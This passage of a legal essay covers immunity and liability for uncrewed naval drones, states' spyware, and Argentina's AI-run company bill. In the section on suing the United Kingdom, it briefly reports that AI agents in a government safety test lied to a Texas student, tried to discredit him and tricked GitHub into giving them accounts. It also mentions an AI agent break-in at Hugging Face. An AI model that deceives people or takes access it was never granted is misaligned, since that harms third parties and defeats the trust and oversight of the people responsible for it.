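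Kraska and Pedrozo go too far in wanting Washington to warn that it would treat further interference with its survey ships or reconnaissance aircraft as a hostile act, and that American forces might respond in self-defence. Under the *Oil Platforms* standard of necessity, a navy would struggle to show that it needed to use force to keep an unarmed glider.

### The gliders nobody claimed

Indonesians recovered three identical gliders from their own waters, in March 2019, January 2020 and December 2020. A fisherman found the last one near Selayar Island, off South Sulawesi. Janes, a defence publisher, identified it from photographs as a Chinese Haiyi, or Sea Wing. The Indonesian navy's chief of staff, Admiral Yudo Margono, was more careful, saying that the glider had no writing on the outside and that no country had claimed it (Asia Pacific Solidarity Network, 2021).

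The navy displayed the glider at a press conference and kept it for study. The Strategist notes that China apparently did not protest, although it does protest when Indonesia detains Chinese fishing boats.

The Jakarta Post's *Navy to propose stricter regulations for research vessels, UUV* (2021) quotes Yudo as saying that no national or international regulations covered underwater drones. He is right that no rules were written specifically for them, but UNCLOS requires research equipment to carry markings that identify where it is registered. It also requires foreign states to get permission before doing research in another state's territorial sea.

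Those rules help explain why an owner might keep quiet. If China had claimed the Selayar glider and demanded it back, Indonesia could have asked what the glider was doing there, who had approved its survey and why it was unmarked. The United States did not have this problem in 2016, because it believed its survey was lawful and was willing to say so.

China's silence doesn't prove that it thinks gliders lack immunity. It may not have known where the glider was, or may have thought the device wasn't worth a quarrel with Indonesia. The glider might also have belonged to a research institute rather than the navy.

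### What a claim of immunity concedes

A state that wants its device back has to say that it owns the device and that the device was on government service, because a finder can't respect the immunity of an owner it doesn't know. Ownership and government service are also two of the main facts an injured state would need to attribute the device's conduct to the owner state.

The ICJ drew a similar connection for officials in a 2008 case between Djibouti and France. It said that a state claiming immunity for one of its organs is expected to notify the other state, and that by doing so it assumes responsibility for any internationally wrongful act the organ committed. The case concerned court proceedings, but the reasoning carries over well to equipment at sea. UNCLOS also pairs immunity with responsibility for government ships. Article 32 preserves their immunity in foreign territorial waters,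 and Article 31 makes the flag state responsible for loss or damage if they break the coastal state's rules.

An owner can acknowledge a device without conceding that it did anything unlawful. The United States admitted owning the glider but maintained that its survey complied with international law. An owner could also argue that someone else had taken control of its device, though it could no longer deny any connection with the device.

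By contrast, a state that denies owning a device has no basis for objecting when another state opens it up and keeps it. If the state says nothing at first, its immunity doesn't formally lapse, and a late claim might still oblige the finder to return the device. By then, the finder may have taken it apart and copied its data.

A state can also offer an innocent explanation for an object without claiming or disowning it. In April 2026, Indonesian fishers near the Lombok Strait found a torpedo-shaped object marked with Chinese characters and the logo of a state-owned shipbuilder. Sutton, in *Chinese Moored Underwater Sensor*, identified it as a sensor designed to be moored, so it was probably not a vehicle. According to Lokmat Times, China's foreign ministry said that it had no "specific details", but that research equipment sometimes malfunctions and drifts into other countries' waters.

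In the Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights*, written before the sensor's status was clear, Dita Liliansa thought Indonesia could confiscate the sensor if it wasn't a ship. If it was an immune government ship, Indonesia could only require it to leave or give it back, and hold the flag state responsible for any damage. The shipbuilder's logo isn't enough to establish which case applies. State ownership of a company doesn't by itself make the company's conduct the state's, and the company might have been using the sensor commercially. China could have cleared up much of the uncertainty by claiming the sensor, but it would then have had to explain how the sensor got there.

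## Iran's seizure of US sail drones in 2022 and the question of warship status

At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2022, the US Navy saw an Iranian ship, the *Shahid Baziar*, towing away one of its uncrewed boats in the Persian Gulf. The boat was a Saildrone Explorer, a 23-foot wind-powered craft with cameras, radar and other sensors. The *Shahid Baziar* belonged to the navy of the Revolutionary Guards, which is separate from Iran's regular navy. The US Navy's Middle East command, NAVCENT, reported in *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022) that an American patrol ship and a helicopter responded, and that the Iranians released the tow line about four hours later.

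On 1 September, an Iranian navy frigate, the *Jamaran*, lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers stayed nearby overnight and talked to the frigate's crew, and the *Jamaran* returned the drones at 8 a.m. the next day, about 18 hours after taking them. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) says the drones were unarmed and were taking unclassified photographs at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane.

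The United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2022) quotes General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, as calling the first seizure illegal. In its two statements, NAVCENT did not call the boats warships or claim sovereign immunity for them, although the Pentagon had claimed immunity for the *Bowditch*'s glider in 2016. But the Navy had updated its legal handbook in March 2022, and its position was that a warship need not have anyone on board.

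### Who owned and ran the boats

NAVCENT described the Gulf boat as "U.S. government property" that the US 5th Fleet operated. The Red Sea statement also says that the 5th Fleet operated the boats but doesn't say who owned them. The wording may be the only difference, but the Navy did lease some of its uncrewed craft. In *Quick-fielding contracting model touted for US Navy Task Force 59 unmanned systems*, Fabey quotes Navy official Michael Stewart on how Task Force 59, the 5th Fleet's unit for uncrewed systems, obtained equipment: "They see it, lease it, get it into the theatre and test it." Stewart was describing the unit's general practice, not the boats that Iran took.

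The U.S. Navy says its Task Force 59 began testing Saildrones in the Gulf in January 2022, but it does not say whether sailors or the manufacturer's staff steered them.

Using contractors or leasing the boats probably doesn't affect their immunity. Under Article 96 of UNCLOS, a boat the Navy owns keeps its status when contractors run it, and a leased boat also qualifies if the Navy operates it. The case would be harder if a company owned and steered the boat and sold the Navy only the pictures. The rules on contractors might still make the company's conduct an act of the United States, but that wouldn't necessarily make the boat a government ship.

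### Was Iran removing a hazard?

Mark Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese research institute, presented Iran's case in the South China Morning Post article *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*. Iranian news reports said the Gulf boat's navigation system had failed and the boat endangered shipping. Valencia writes that mariners have a customary duty to remove such hazards, and that the Iranians returned the boat after learning it belonged to the US Navy.

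The legal premise is reasonable. In *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, Reynolds and Nasu (2025) agree that uncrewed craft on the high seas, whether autonomous or remotely steered, must show due regard for other users. Reynolds is a US Navy commander, writing in a personal capacity. If a boat really had broken down in a busy part of the Gulf, towing it away might have been sensible.

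The explanation would fit the Red Sea seizure much less well. The Revolutionary Guards had learned two days earlier that the US Navy used Saildrones, and it would be a weak defence for Iran to say that one of its navies hadn't told the other. For the explanation to hold, both boats would also have had to become dangerous at about the same time, but NAVCENT says that they had operated in the area for more than 200 days without incident. The *Jamaran* also kept them overnight, although US Navy destroyers were close by. Most of these details come from the US Navy, but Iran's return of the boats confirms that it accepted whose they were.

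Valencia also suggests that the Gulf boat may have been in Iran's EEZ, where Iran prohibits military activities that conflict with its interests. He adds that UNCLOS requires the coastal state's consent for deploying scientific research equipment. Valencia thinks Iran would argue that the United States can't claim the convention's benefits because it isn't a party to it. But Iran isn't a party either, so by the same argument it couldn't rely on the consent rule unless that rule is also customary law. The EEZ argument does not apply in the Red Sea, where Iran has no coast.

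### What makes a ship a warship

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the external marks of that state's warships, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and has a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

A Saildrone can be a warship only if it is a ship. It has a better claim to be one than the *Bowditch*'s glider because it is a sailing boat, though small and uncrewed. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) write in *The Warship's Remote Operator* that a broad definition of a ship could include a bathtub but not "a mere glider or float". Both are US Navy lawyers who were writing in a personal capacity.

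The Gulf boat appears to have belonged to the armed forces. A lease would make this less clear, since "belonging to" could mean that the forces own a ship or that they have the use of it. Navies have treated leased ships as warships before. Britain's ice patrol ship, HMS *Protector*, was on charter from a Norwegian company when the Royal Navy commissioned it in 2011.

External marks are the easiest requirement to meet, because an uncrewed boat can carry paint and a flag like any other. They are especially important for a Saildrone because scientists use the same type of boat to collect data. Without clear marks, a foreign crew might treat a research boat as a military one.

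The requirement that a warship be under an officer's command is harder to meet. An officer ashore who can see what a boat's sensors detect and send it orders controls it much as a captain on board would. If the boat steers itself, the officer can still choose its mission, limit where it goes and answer for what it does. Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints. But the appointment could become a formality, since an officer listed as commander of fifty boats, most of them out of contact, might have little influence over any of them.

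The crew requirement is the hardest to meet. Sailors at consoles on shore are under military discipline, but a company's technicians normally are not. A boat that runs on its own software has no crew in the ordinary sense, and software can't be subject to military discipline. A navy could count the people who load the boat's missions and monitor it as its crew, but that would be a very loose reading of "manned by".

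### Command and crew ashore

The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* says there "is no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board", as Cheema and Sarandinaki quote it. Valencia objects that declaring a drone to be a warship doesn't make it one, and he is right that a declaration alone can't satisfy Article 29. He also cites two scholars at the US Naval War College, who say that a drone that is going to fight must be a designated warship or come from one. He notes that these boats apparently came from a port in Bahrain. That rule has little bearing on the seizures, because the boats were unarmed and weren't fighting.

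There is also an argument for the American position. Cheema and Sarandinaki trace the requirements for a commander and crew to a 1907 Hague convention on merchant ships converted for war. In their view, its drafters wanted state oversight and military discipline, and did not value having people on board for its own sake. Sailors on shore can provide both. Interpreting the requirements by their purpose also benefits other countries, because it confirms that a state must answer for the boat.

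This is convincing for a boat that sailors steer remotely, but less so for one that steers itself. Military discipline makes people obey orders, so it can't work if nobody is in a position to receive them. According to Cheema and Sarandinaki, the American view is that a vessel meets the requirements as long as someone can control or operate it remotely. A boat designed to stay out of contact for weeks might fail even that test.

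Oddly, having a civilian on board can make an autonomous vessel harder to classify as a warship than having no one on board. The Navy's prototypes *Ranger* and *Mariner* have sailed with civilian masters, who reportedly had a large red button that would stop the vessel and return it to manual control. Cheema and Sarandinaki think that a civilian captain could make such a vessel a naval auxiliary, because civilians command auxiliaries and a naval officer ashore isn't fully in command if a civilian can override the system.

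The Royal Navy's head of legal, Park, has been more cautious in public. In the March 2026 slides *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*, Park treats being a ship as the condition for warship status, immunity and navigational rights, but doesn't say whether command can be remote. Park concentrates on practical duties. An uncrewed vessel should be at least as aware of its surroundings as a crewed vessel of similar size and purpose. Remotely controlled vessels should rescue people as far as their capabilities allow. For fully autonomous vessels, the Royal Navy is waiting for the technology to develop and for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, to issue guidance on rescue.

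### Ship, weapon or equipment

Some lawyers would rather treat uncrewed craft as weapons. Mei Ching Liu sets out the arguments in *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), published by the Singapore research institute RSIS. Calling a craft a weapon would subject it to the legal reviews required by Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol and make clear that its users are responsible for it. Liu also doubts that drones can be warships, partly because they have no crew and partly because most have no room for the shipwrecked, whom the Second Geneva Convention expects warring parties to rescue.

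The rescue argument is weaker than it seems, because submarines also have little spare room and nobody doubts that they can be warships. A rescue in June 2026 weakened it further. Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026) reports that a Corsair, a 24-foot autonomous boat, picked up the crew of a crashed American helicopter.

The weapon label suits what three Corsairs did in July, when they struck a maintenance facility for ships and submarines at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in the first known American use of sea drones in combat. A boat that destroys itself on its target works much like a torpedo, and the question of a crew doesn't arise for torpedoes. But the same type of boat rescued aircrew in June, so its legal status has to depend on how a navy uses it as well as on how it is built. Liu recommends classifying drones case by case, and accepts that an unarmed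 one can't sensibly be a weapon.

If a Saildrone isn't a ship, the main remaining alternative is to class it as equipment. Its owner could still claim immunity for it as state property, as Schmitt and Goddard argued for the *Bowditch*'s glider.

### What depends on the label

| Legal status | Immunity in peacetime | Innocent passage through foreign waters | Rights in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes, under Article 95 on the high seas and Article 32 in a foreign territorial sea | Yes | Can attack, stop and search merchant ships, and enforce a blockade |
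| Other government ship on non-commercial service, including a naval auxiliary | Yes, under Articles 96 and 32 | Yes | Can support warships but has no right to fight |
| Weapon or equipment | Arguable, as state property | No right of its own | Armed forces can use a lawful weapon, but it has no rights of its own |

Whether the Saildrones were warships made little difference in the 2022 seizures. If they were ships, Article 96 of UNCLOS gave them the same immunity on the high seas that Article 95 gives warships, and both articles also apply in the EEZ. So Valencia could be right that the Saildrones weren't warships but wrong that their immunity is hard to defend.

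Innocent passage is the right of a ship to cross another state's territorial sea without permission, provided it does nothing against that state's peace, good order or security. This right would be of limited use to a Saildrone doing its usual work. Passage has to be continuous and quick, so a boat that loiters for months isn't passing through. Gathering information that harms the coastal state's security also makes passage non-innocent.

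Warship status matters more in a war. If the United States sent an uncrewed boat to stop a neutral tanker and search it for weapons, the tanker's flag state could object that only a warship may do this. It would then matter whether the boat had a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew. The attack on Bandar Abbas doesn't raise the issue in the same way, because armed forces can fire a missile from land without a warship.

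Immunity also loses most of its value in war. On 8 September 2026, the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had taken an American underwater drone (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). US Central Command confirmed that a drone had malfunctioned while surveying the area "in support of ongoing operations" (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*). In an armed conflict, a state may capture and keep its enemy's military equipment. Iran therefore had a much better legal basis for holding this drone, even if it was a ship, than for holding the Saildrones in 2022.

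### The flag state's bill

A state that calls its uncrewed boat a ship also takes on responsibility for it. Under Article 31 of UNCLOS, the flag state is responsible for any loss or damage to the coastal state that results when a warship or other non-commercial government ship breaks the coastal state's rules on passage, the convention or other international law.

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat is crossing Saudi Arabia's territorial sea when its software fails to recognise a Saudi coastguard vessel and rams it. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, so Saudi Arabia would have a good case that the boat broke them. It wouldn't have to identify the officer, programmer or contractor at fault, because Article 31 refers to non-compliance by the ship. That avoids much of the argument about whether a machine's decision involves enough human conduct.

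Article 31 makes the flag state pay only if the coastal state shows that the ship broke a rule and that this caused the damage. It covers the coastal state's losses, not those of a passing foreign tanker. It belongs to the rules on passage through the territorial sea, so it wouldn't cover a collision on the high seas. Article 42 contains a similar rule for states bordering international straits such as Hormuz.

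Article 32 expressly makes the immunity that the United States claims subject to Article 31. It would therefore be difficult for the United States to accept that immunity but reject Article 31 on the ground that it isn't a party to UNCLOS.

Uncrewed boats also complicate the coastal state's usual remedy. If a warship breaks the rules on passage and ignores a request to comply, Article 30 lets the coastal state order it to leave. An uncrewed boat may not be able to process the request, and a coastguard crew may not know whom to call. The flag state should at least make sure someone can answer, because otherwise the coastal state could reasonably treat silence as a refusal.

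If the boat were only equipment, Article 31 wouldn't apply. Saudi Arabia could still attribute the navy's use of it to the United States under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, but would need to identify an obligation that this use had broken. Liu warns that a government might exploit this uncertainty by leaving its drones unclassified while using them to harass another state's shipping. Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that a state that wants a warship's rights for an uncrewed system must also accept the responsibilities.

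### The IMO's code for autonomous merchant ships

Governments have gone further in writing rules for merchant ships. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) explains that the agency adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) says the code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, although the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable.

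IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have applied to the Saildrones even if it had been mandatory.

The code defines an "agent" as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, but the master must be human. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should be able to intervene when necessary. Several people may take turns as master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master can be at a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Britain's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* also allows only one master at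 a time on remotely operated civilian vessels.

Da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, points out that Article 94 requires a qualified master and officers but doesn't require them to be on the bridge. This weakens the argument that a vessel can't be a ship if its captain is ashore. But the MASS Code is a voluntary code for cargo ships and can't change the separate definition of a warship. It also requires that the master be able to intervene, which counts against treating a naval boat that nobody can contact as under an officer's command.

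The code does not settle who pays for an accident or whether a state is responsible for what the software did. Da Luz is more worried about a "capability gap", in which the person named as master lacks the information, time or controls to do the job. The code is meant to prevent this partly by requiring ships to record enough data to reconstruct automated decisions, keep it for at least 30 days and give it to investigators on request. Similar data from the Saildrone in the Gulf could show whether its navigation system had failed, as the Iranian reports claimed, but the code does not require the US Navy to release it.

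## Suing a foreign state over what its software did

On 27 July 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled that two Bahraini activists could sue Bahrain in England for allegedly hacking their computers from abroad with the spyware FinSpy. An American appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2017 in a case about the same spyware. These are the closest decided cases on whether a victim can sue a foreign government over software that the government runs from its own territory, although FinSpy is not an AI agent, because it does what its operators tell it.

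### Doe v. Ethiopia

The plaintiff, who used the pseudonym Kidane, had fled Ethiopia and become an American citizen. In late 2012 or early 2013, he opened an email attachment that allegedly installed FinSpy on his home computer in Maryland. The program recorded what he and his family did and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. Kidane sued Ethiopia for illegal wiretapping and for invasion of privacy, a tort (a civil wrong for which a victim can claim damages).

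The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes foreign states immune in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. Kidane relied on the exception for non-commercial torts, which covers injury, death and property damage "occurring in the United States" and caused by a foreign state's tortious act. American courts have read this to require that the entire tort take place in the United States, including the act that caused the injury.

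In *John Doe, Also Known as Kidane, Appellant v. The Federal Democratic Republic*, Judge Henderson held that Kidane's claim failed this test. Whoever intended to spy on him was abroad, and so were the programmers. The infection began outside the United States, although it was complete only when Kidane opened the attachment in Maryland.

EFF, a digital rights group that represented Kidane, asked the court to reconsider, describing FinSpy as Ethiopia's "digital agent" on his computer (EFF, 2017). The court let the decision stand.

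Earlier courts had allowed suits over killings that foreign governments allegedly ordered. In one case, Chilean agents planted a car bomb in Washington. In another, gunmen allegedly acting for a Taiwanese admiral shot a man in California. Henderson distinguished these cases because the killings were torts regardless of what anyone had done abroad.

That distinction is coherent, but it gives a state more protection when it sends software than when it sends a killer. A gunman's own intent makes the shooting a tort where it happens. The law doesn't recognise intent in software, so a court has to look to the people who sent it, who will usually be abroad. An AI agent that ran on a server in Virginia and picked its own victim would behave more like the gunman, but a court would probably still look to its operators' intent.

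### Shehabi v. Bahrain

Saeed Shehabi, a journalist, and Moosa Mohammed, a photographer, live in Britain and campaign for democracy in Bahrain. They say that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from about September 2011, and could then copy their files and switch on their microphones and cameras. Both say they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out in 2014. Bahrain denies the hacking. The courts have assumed that the hacking happened, but only for the purpose of deciding whether Bahrain is immune.

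Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 removes immunity for death, personal injury and damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain argued that its operators would have acted in Bahrain. The High Court rejected that argument in 2023 and the Court of Appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court agreed with both courts by three votes to two.

The majority in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler, 2026) relied mainly on the wording of the Act. It requires "an act" in the UK that legally caused the injury, so other causes can lie abroad. It does not require the person responsible to have been in Britain. A 1972 European convention on state immunity does, and the judges concluded that Parliament had deliberately left that requirement out. They held that an act includes one "done using mechanical, electrical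 or other automated or remote means", so installing FinSpy on a computer in England and switching on the computer's microphone were acts in England.

The majority also thought Bahrain's reading would produce arbitrary results. Bahrain accepted that a state has no immunity if its agents come to Britain and murder someone, as in the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko. But on Bahrain's reading, the state would be immune if an official abroad committed the same murder by drone, or if its hackers shut down hospital computers and patients died.

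Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the majority had confused acts with their effects. If someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, the shooting takes place in Scotland and the injury in England. In the same way, a hacker who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and what the computer in London does is an effect of that act.

His stronger argument was that the ruling puts Britain in breach of customary international law. The majority admitted that nobody had shown them a decided case in which a court took jurisdiction when the state's agent was abroad. They replied that Parliament had a reasonable basis for its broad exception in 1978, and they left open what customary law requires. This reasoning settles English law but gives foreign courts less reason to follow the decision.

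WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) calls the ruling controversial and says it could lead to many cases. Shehabi and Mohammed still have to prove their claims. If they win, they will need to find Bahraini property that isn't immune from enforcement.

The majority said that hacking of this kind, if proved, would be "an exercise of sovereign power in breach of international law". That may be awkward for the British government, which holds that sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace. A state complaining about British agents on its networks could now quote Britain's highest court in reply.

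### Where software acts

The two courts disagreed less about the facts than one might expect from their results. Henderson accepted that the infection was completed in Maryland, but under the American rule a claim fails if even one essential step took place abroad. The English rule allows a claim to survive on the basis of a single causative act in Britain.

Lloyd-Jones and colleagues attribute the difference partly to wording, since the American statute refers to "the tortious act" and the British one to "an act". Wording explains only part of the difference, because the American exception requires the injury to occur in the United States but doesn't say where the act must occur. The statute's purpose probably matters more. Congress was mainly thinking of traffic accidents, so Henderson found it unsurprising that the exception didn't cover espionage from overseas.

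The English reasoning better explains where software acts, and it suits AI agents particularly well. The majority said that the word "act" does not distinguish between human and non-human agency. An agent might take hundreds of steps on a machine in London after its operator abroad has given the last instruction. Under Leggatt's approach, a court would have to treat them all as effects of the operator pressing a key at the start.

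They also said that the act must be attributable to the foreign state. Attribution was simple for FinSpy, assuming Bahrain's people operated it. If a state's AI agent abandoned its task, the state could concede that the agent acted in Britain but still deny that the act was attributable to the state.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus spyware to governments. WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019, after attackers used a flaw in its service to deliver spyware to about 1,400 users. NSO claimed immunity because it had acted for foreign governments.

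NSO asked for the older, judge-made immunity that foreign officials can sometimes claim for official acts. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that claim, holding that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act alone governs immunity for every kind of organisation. The Act protects foreign states and their agencies, including companies that a state majority-owns, but NSO was a private company. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

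Whether NSO was immune from suit depended on what kind of entity it was, not on the work it did. A company that works only for governments, on tasks that only governments may order, can still be sued like any other company.

The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable in December 2024. JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages* reports that the court rejected NSO's argument that it was not responsible for what its clients did. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek. On 17 October, Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO had said such an order could force it out of business. It appealed against the liability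 findings, the damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

Location helped WhatsApp, though it had not helped Kidane. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* points out that the attackers exploited servers in California, which supported hearing the case there. NSO could not rely on the entire-tort rule, because that rule only limits an exception to a foreign state's immunity.

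A plaintiff is also more likely to get evidence from a company than from a state. Courthouse News reports that NSO faced sanctions for refusing to produce the complete Pegasus code. A state that establishes its immunity early usually avoids having to produce such evidence.

### Could the student or GitHub sue the United Kingdom?

Nobody has reported a lawsuit over the British test of July 2026, so this section applies the American statute to the published facts. The AI Security Institute is part of the British state, so the United Kingdom would be the defendant and would be presumed immune.

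Sinan Can Demir, the Texas student, told Reuters in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026) that the agent "was clearly lying to me", and SC Media describes the agent's attempt to discredit him. These facts suggest claims for deceit or defamation, but the tort exception excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation, deceit, libel or slander. Demir could instead sue over officials' carelessness in running the test, but a judge might decide that this claim still arose out of the lies. GitHub would have the same difficulty with any claim that the agents tricked it into giving them accounts.

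Demir was in Texas and GitHub is an American company, but the entire-tort rule would probably still defeat both their claims. The institute hasn't said where its machines were. If it rented servers in the United States, a plaintiff could argue that the agent did everything there. But a negligence claim would be about officials opening the internet connection and switching off the filters, presumably from Britain. The ruling against Kidane would not bind a judge in Texas, but other American courts have applied the same rule. In 2019, for example, a New York court dismissed the Democratic National Committee's suit against Russia over the hacking of its computers.

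**Damage.** Demir has described being shocked, which falls well short of a personal injury. GitHub helped remove what the agents left behind, but it would have to show that this work repaired damage to its property and was not just an expense.

**Discretionary functions.** A foreign state also keeps its immunity if the claim is based on a discretionary function, even if officials abused their discretion. American courts generally ask whether officials had a choice and whether it was the kind of choice that involves weighing public policy. The decisions to open the internet connection and switch off the filters fit this exclusion well, because AISI made them deliberately to learn how dangerous the models could be. It is harder to apply the exclusion to the faulty prompts, which were mistakes made without weighing any policy.

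The plaintiffs could cite the trial court in Kidane's case, which held that the exclusion can't protect illegal conduct (Letters Blogatory, *Case of the Day*, 2016). The appeals court left the point undecided. The argument would be weaker against the United Kingdom because the institute's staff had not told their agents to attack anyone, whereas Ethiopia had allegedly set out to commit a crime.

A tort claim would therefore very probably fail. GitHub might do better with a claim for breach of its terms of service, because the statute has a separate exception for commercial activity. Courts classify an activity by its nature, not its purpose. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and OpenAI and Anthropic run similar tests, so the United Kingdom could not easily argue that only governments do these things. It could, however, argue that opening a free account hardly counts as commercial activity.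 Even if GitHub won, its damages would probably be small.

Demir could avoid the immunity problem by suing the British government in England. State immunity protects a state only in other countries' courts, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for many torts. He would still need to show an injury that the law recognises.

The result could be very different if the countries were reversed. Suppose an American agency's test agent harassed a student in London until the student became ill. After *Shehabi*, the student could sue the United States in an English court, even if all the officials involved had stayed in Maryland.

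### Agents run by states and by firms

If Hugging Face sues OpenAI in an American court over the July break-in, OpenAI can't claim state immunity. If a foreign ministry's AI agents had done the same thing from abroad, the entire-tort rule would probably have ended a damages claim before the court examined the evidence. Hugging Face would then have to hope that the US government took up its case, even though the ministry's conduct would be easier to attribute to a state than OpenAI's.

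A contractor can be sued over work that its client ordered. If a foreign court followed the American court's reasoning about NSO, the American companies that are to hack foreign criminal groups for their government would have no immunity, even if the United States did. Other courts might be more willing to grant it, since the NSO decision interpreted an American statute. A careful company would still want the government to promise in the contract to cover its losses.

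In an American court, a foreign government is best protected when its own staff run the agent from their own country. If it hires a firm to run the agent, the victim can sue the firm, and if it sends an officer to run it in the United States, the victim may be able to sue the government itself. In England, *Shehabi* removed much of the advantage of running the agent from abroad, but only for death, personal injury and damage to tangible property. A government whose agent only copied a British company's files would probably still be immune there.

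## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

A victim who can sue the company behind an AI agent can collect damages only if the company has money or someone else is liable for its debts. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would let companies do all their ordinary business through AI agents, with no employees. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law.

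Milei calls companies run by AI "non-human corporations", and reports differ on what they would be. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) describes the plan as legal personality for companies that AI manages, which is easy to mistake for legal personality for the AI itself. Milei promised AI companies limited liability on a visit to New York in September, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). But Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

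The government's own text, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), resolves most of this. It is labelled a preliminary draft, but its article numbers match those that lawyers cite for the new company type in the bill before Congress. Under Article 3, the company is the legal person, as with any other company, and the AI is something it uses.

### Automated companies and DAOs

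Under Article 14, a company of any type is an "automated company" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for ordinary operations. Its bylaws must declare this, and its name must include the word "Automatizada". Article 1 still requires one or more persons to form the company and contribute to it. An AI agent is not a person in Argentine law, so it can't be a founder or an owner.

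The owners appoint administrators, who must be humans or legal persons. A legal person that takes the job must name one human to do it. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to run operations or make decisions, so an agent could set prices, accept customers and choose suppliers. The administrators remain liable and must configure the system and supervise both it and its results.

The bill also creates a new company type for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's rules run as software, usually on a blockchain, and its members often hold digital tokens instead of shares. The software can control the DAO's governance and profit distribution as well as its daily business.

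| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who forms it | At least one human or legal person, who becomes a member | A promoter, who need not be a member |
| Who represents it | An administrator or other representative, depending on the type of company | One or more human beings |
| Whose assets pay for harm | The company's | The DAO's |
| Which individuals may also have to pay | Administrators who caused the harm through negligence or on purpose | A representative who acted on purpose, abused their powers, or broke the law, the bylaws or their instructions |

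Milei has said that human shareholders would be optional, but an automated company can do without them only if another company owns it. A DAO comes closer to his description because its founding document doesn't have to list any members. However, only members whose identity has been checked may acquire tokens, and the bill's articles on DAOs don't provide for an AI to hold tokens or for a DAO to have no members.

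### Who pays when the agent causes harm

The promoter's unlimited liability covers only obligations taken on to set up and register the DAO, such as a lawyer's bill. After registration, the DAO takes over those debts and the promoter is free of them. If the DAO's software defrauds a customer a year later, the promoter is not liable as promoter. Stanciuc correctly limits this liability to obligations at formation, but the line under the headline, about "a human on the hook for its debts", suggests that it is much broader.

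Milei's promise of limited liability is accurate for the owners. They can lose only what they agreed to contribute, even if the company leaves wages or taxes unpaid. They can also generally set the company's capital at any amount. The public file on each company contains no accounts, so a customer can't check there whether the company has any money.

Article 14 makes an automated company pay for damage that its AI agents cause, and doesn't mention fault. A court could read this as strict liability, but that wouldn't help victims much if the company had no assets.

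A victim could then sue the company's administrators directly, and failing to supervise an agent looks like a clear breach of Article 102. But administrators are never strictly liable, and the bill protects informed business decisions made in good faith. A court can also make the company's owners or controllers pay if they used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The victim doesn't have to prove that the owners or controllers intended harm, although judges are supposed to use this power sparingly.

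Liability is weaker for a DAO. Ordinary carelessness isn't among the grounds on which its representative must pay. The duty to supervise AI belongs to the general rules on administrators, which apply to a DAO only where they are compatible with its form, and lawyers could dispute whether a DAO needs administrators at all. This gap matters more to victims than any of the promoter's obligations.

### Where the bill stands

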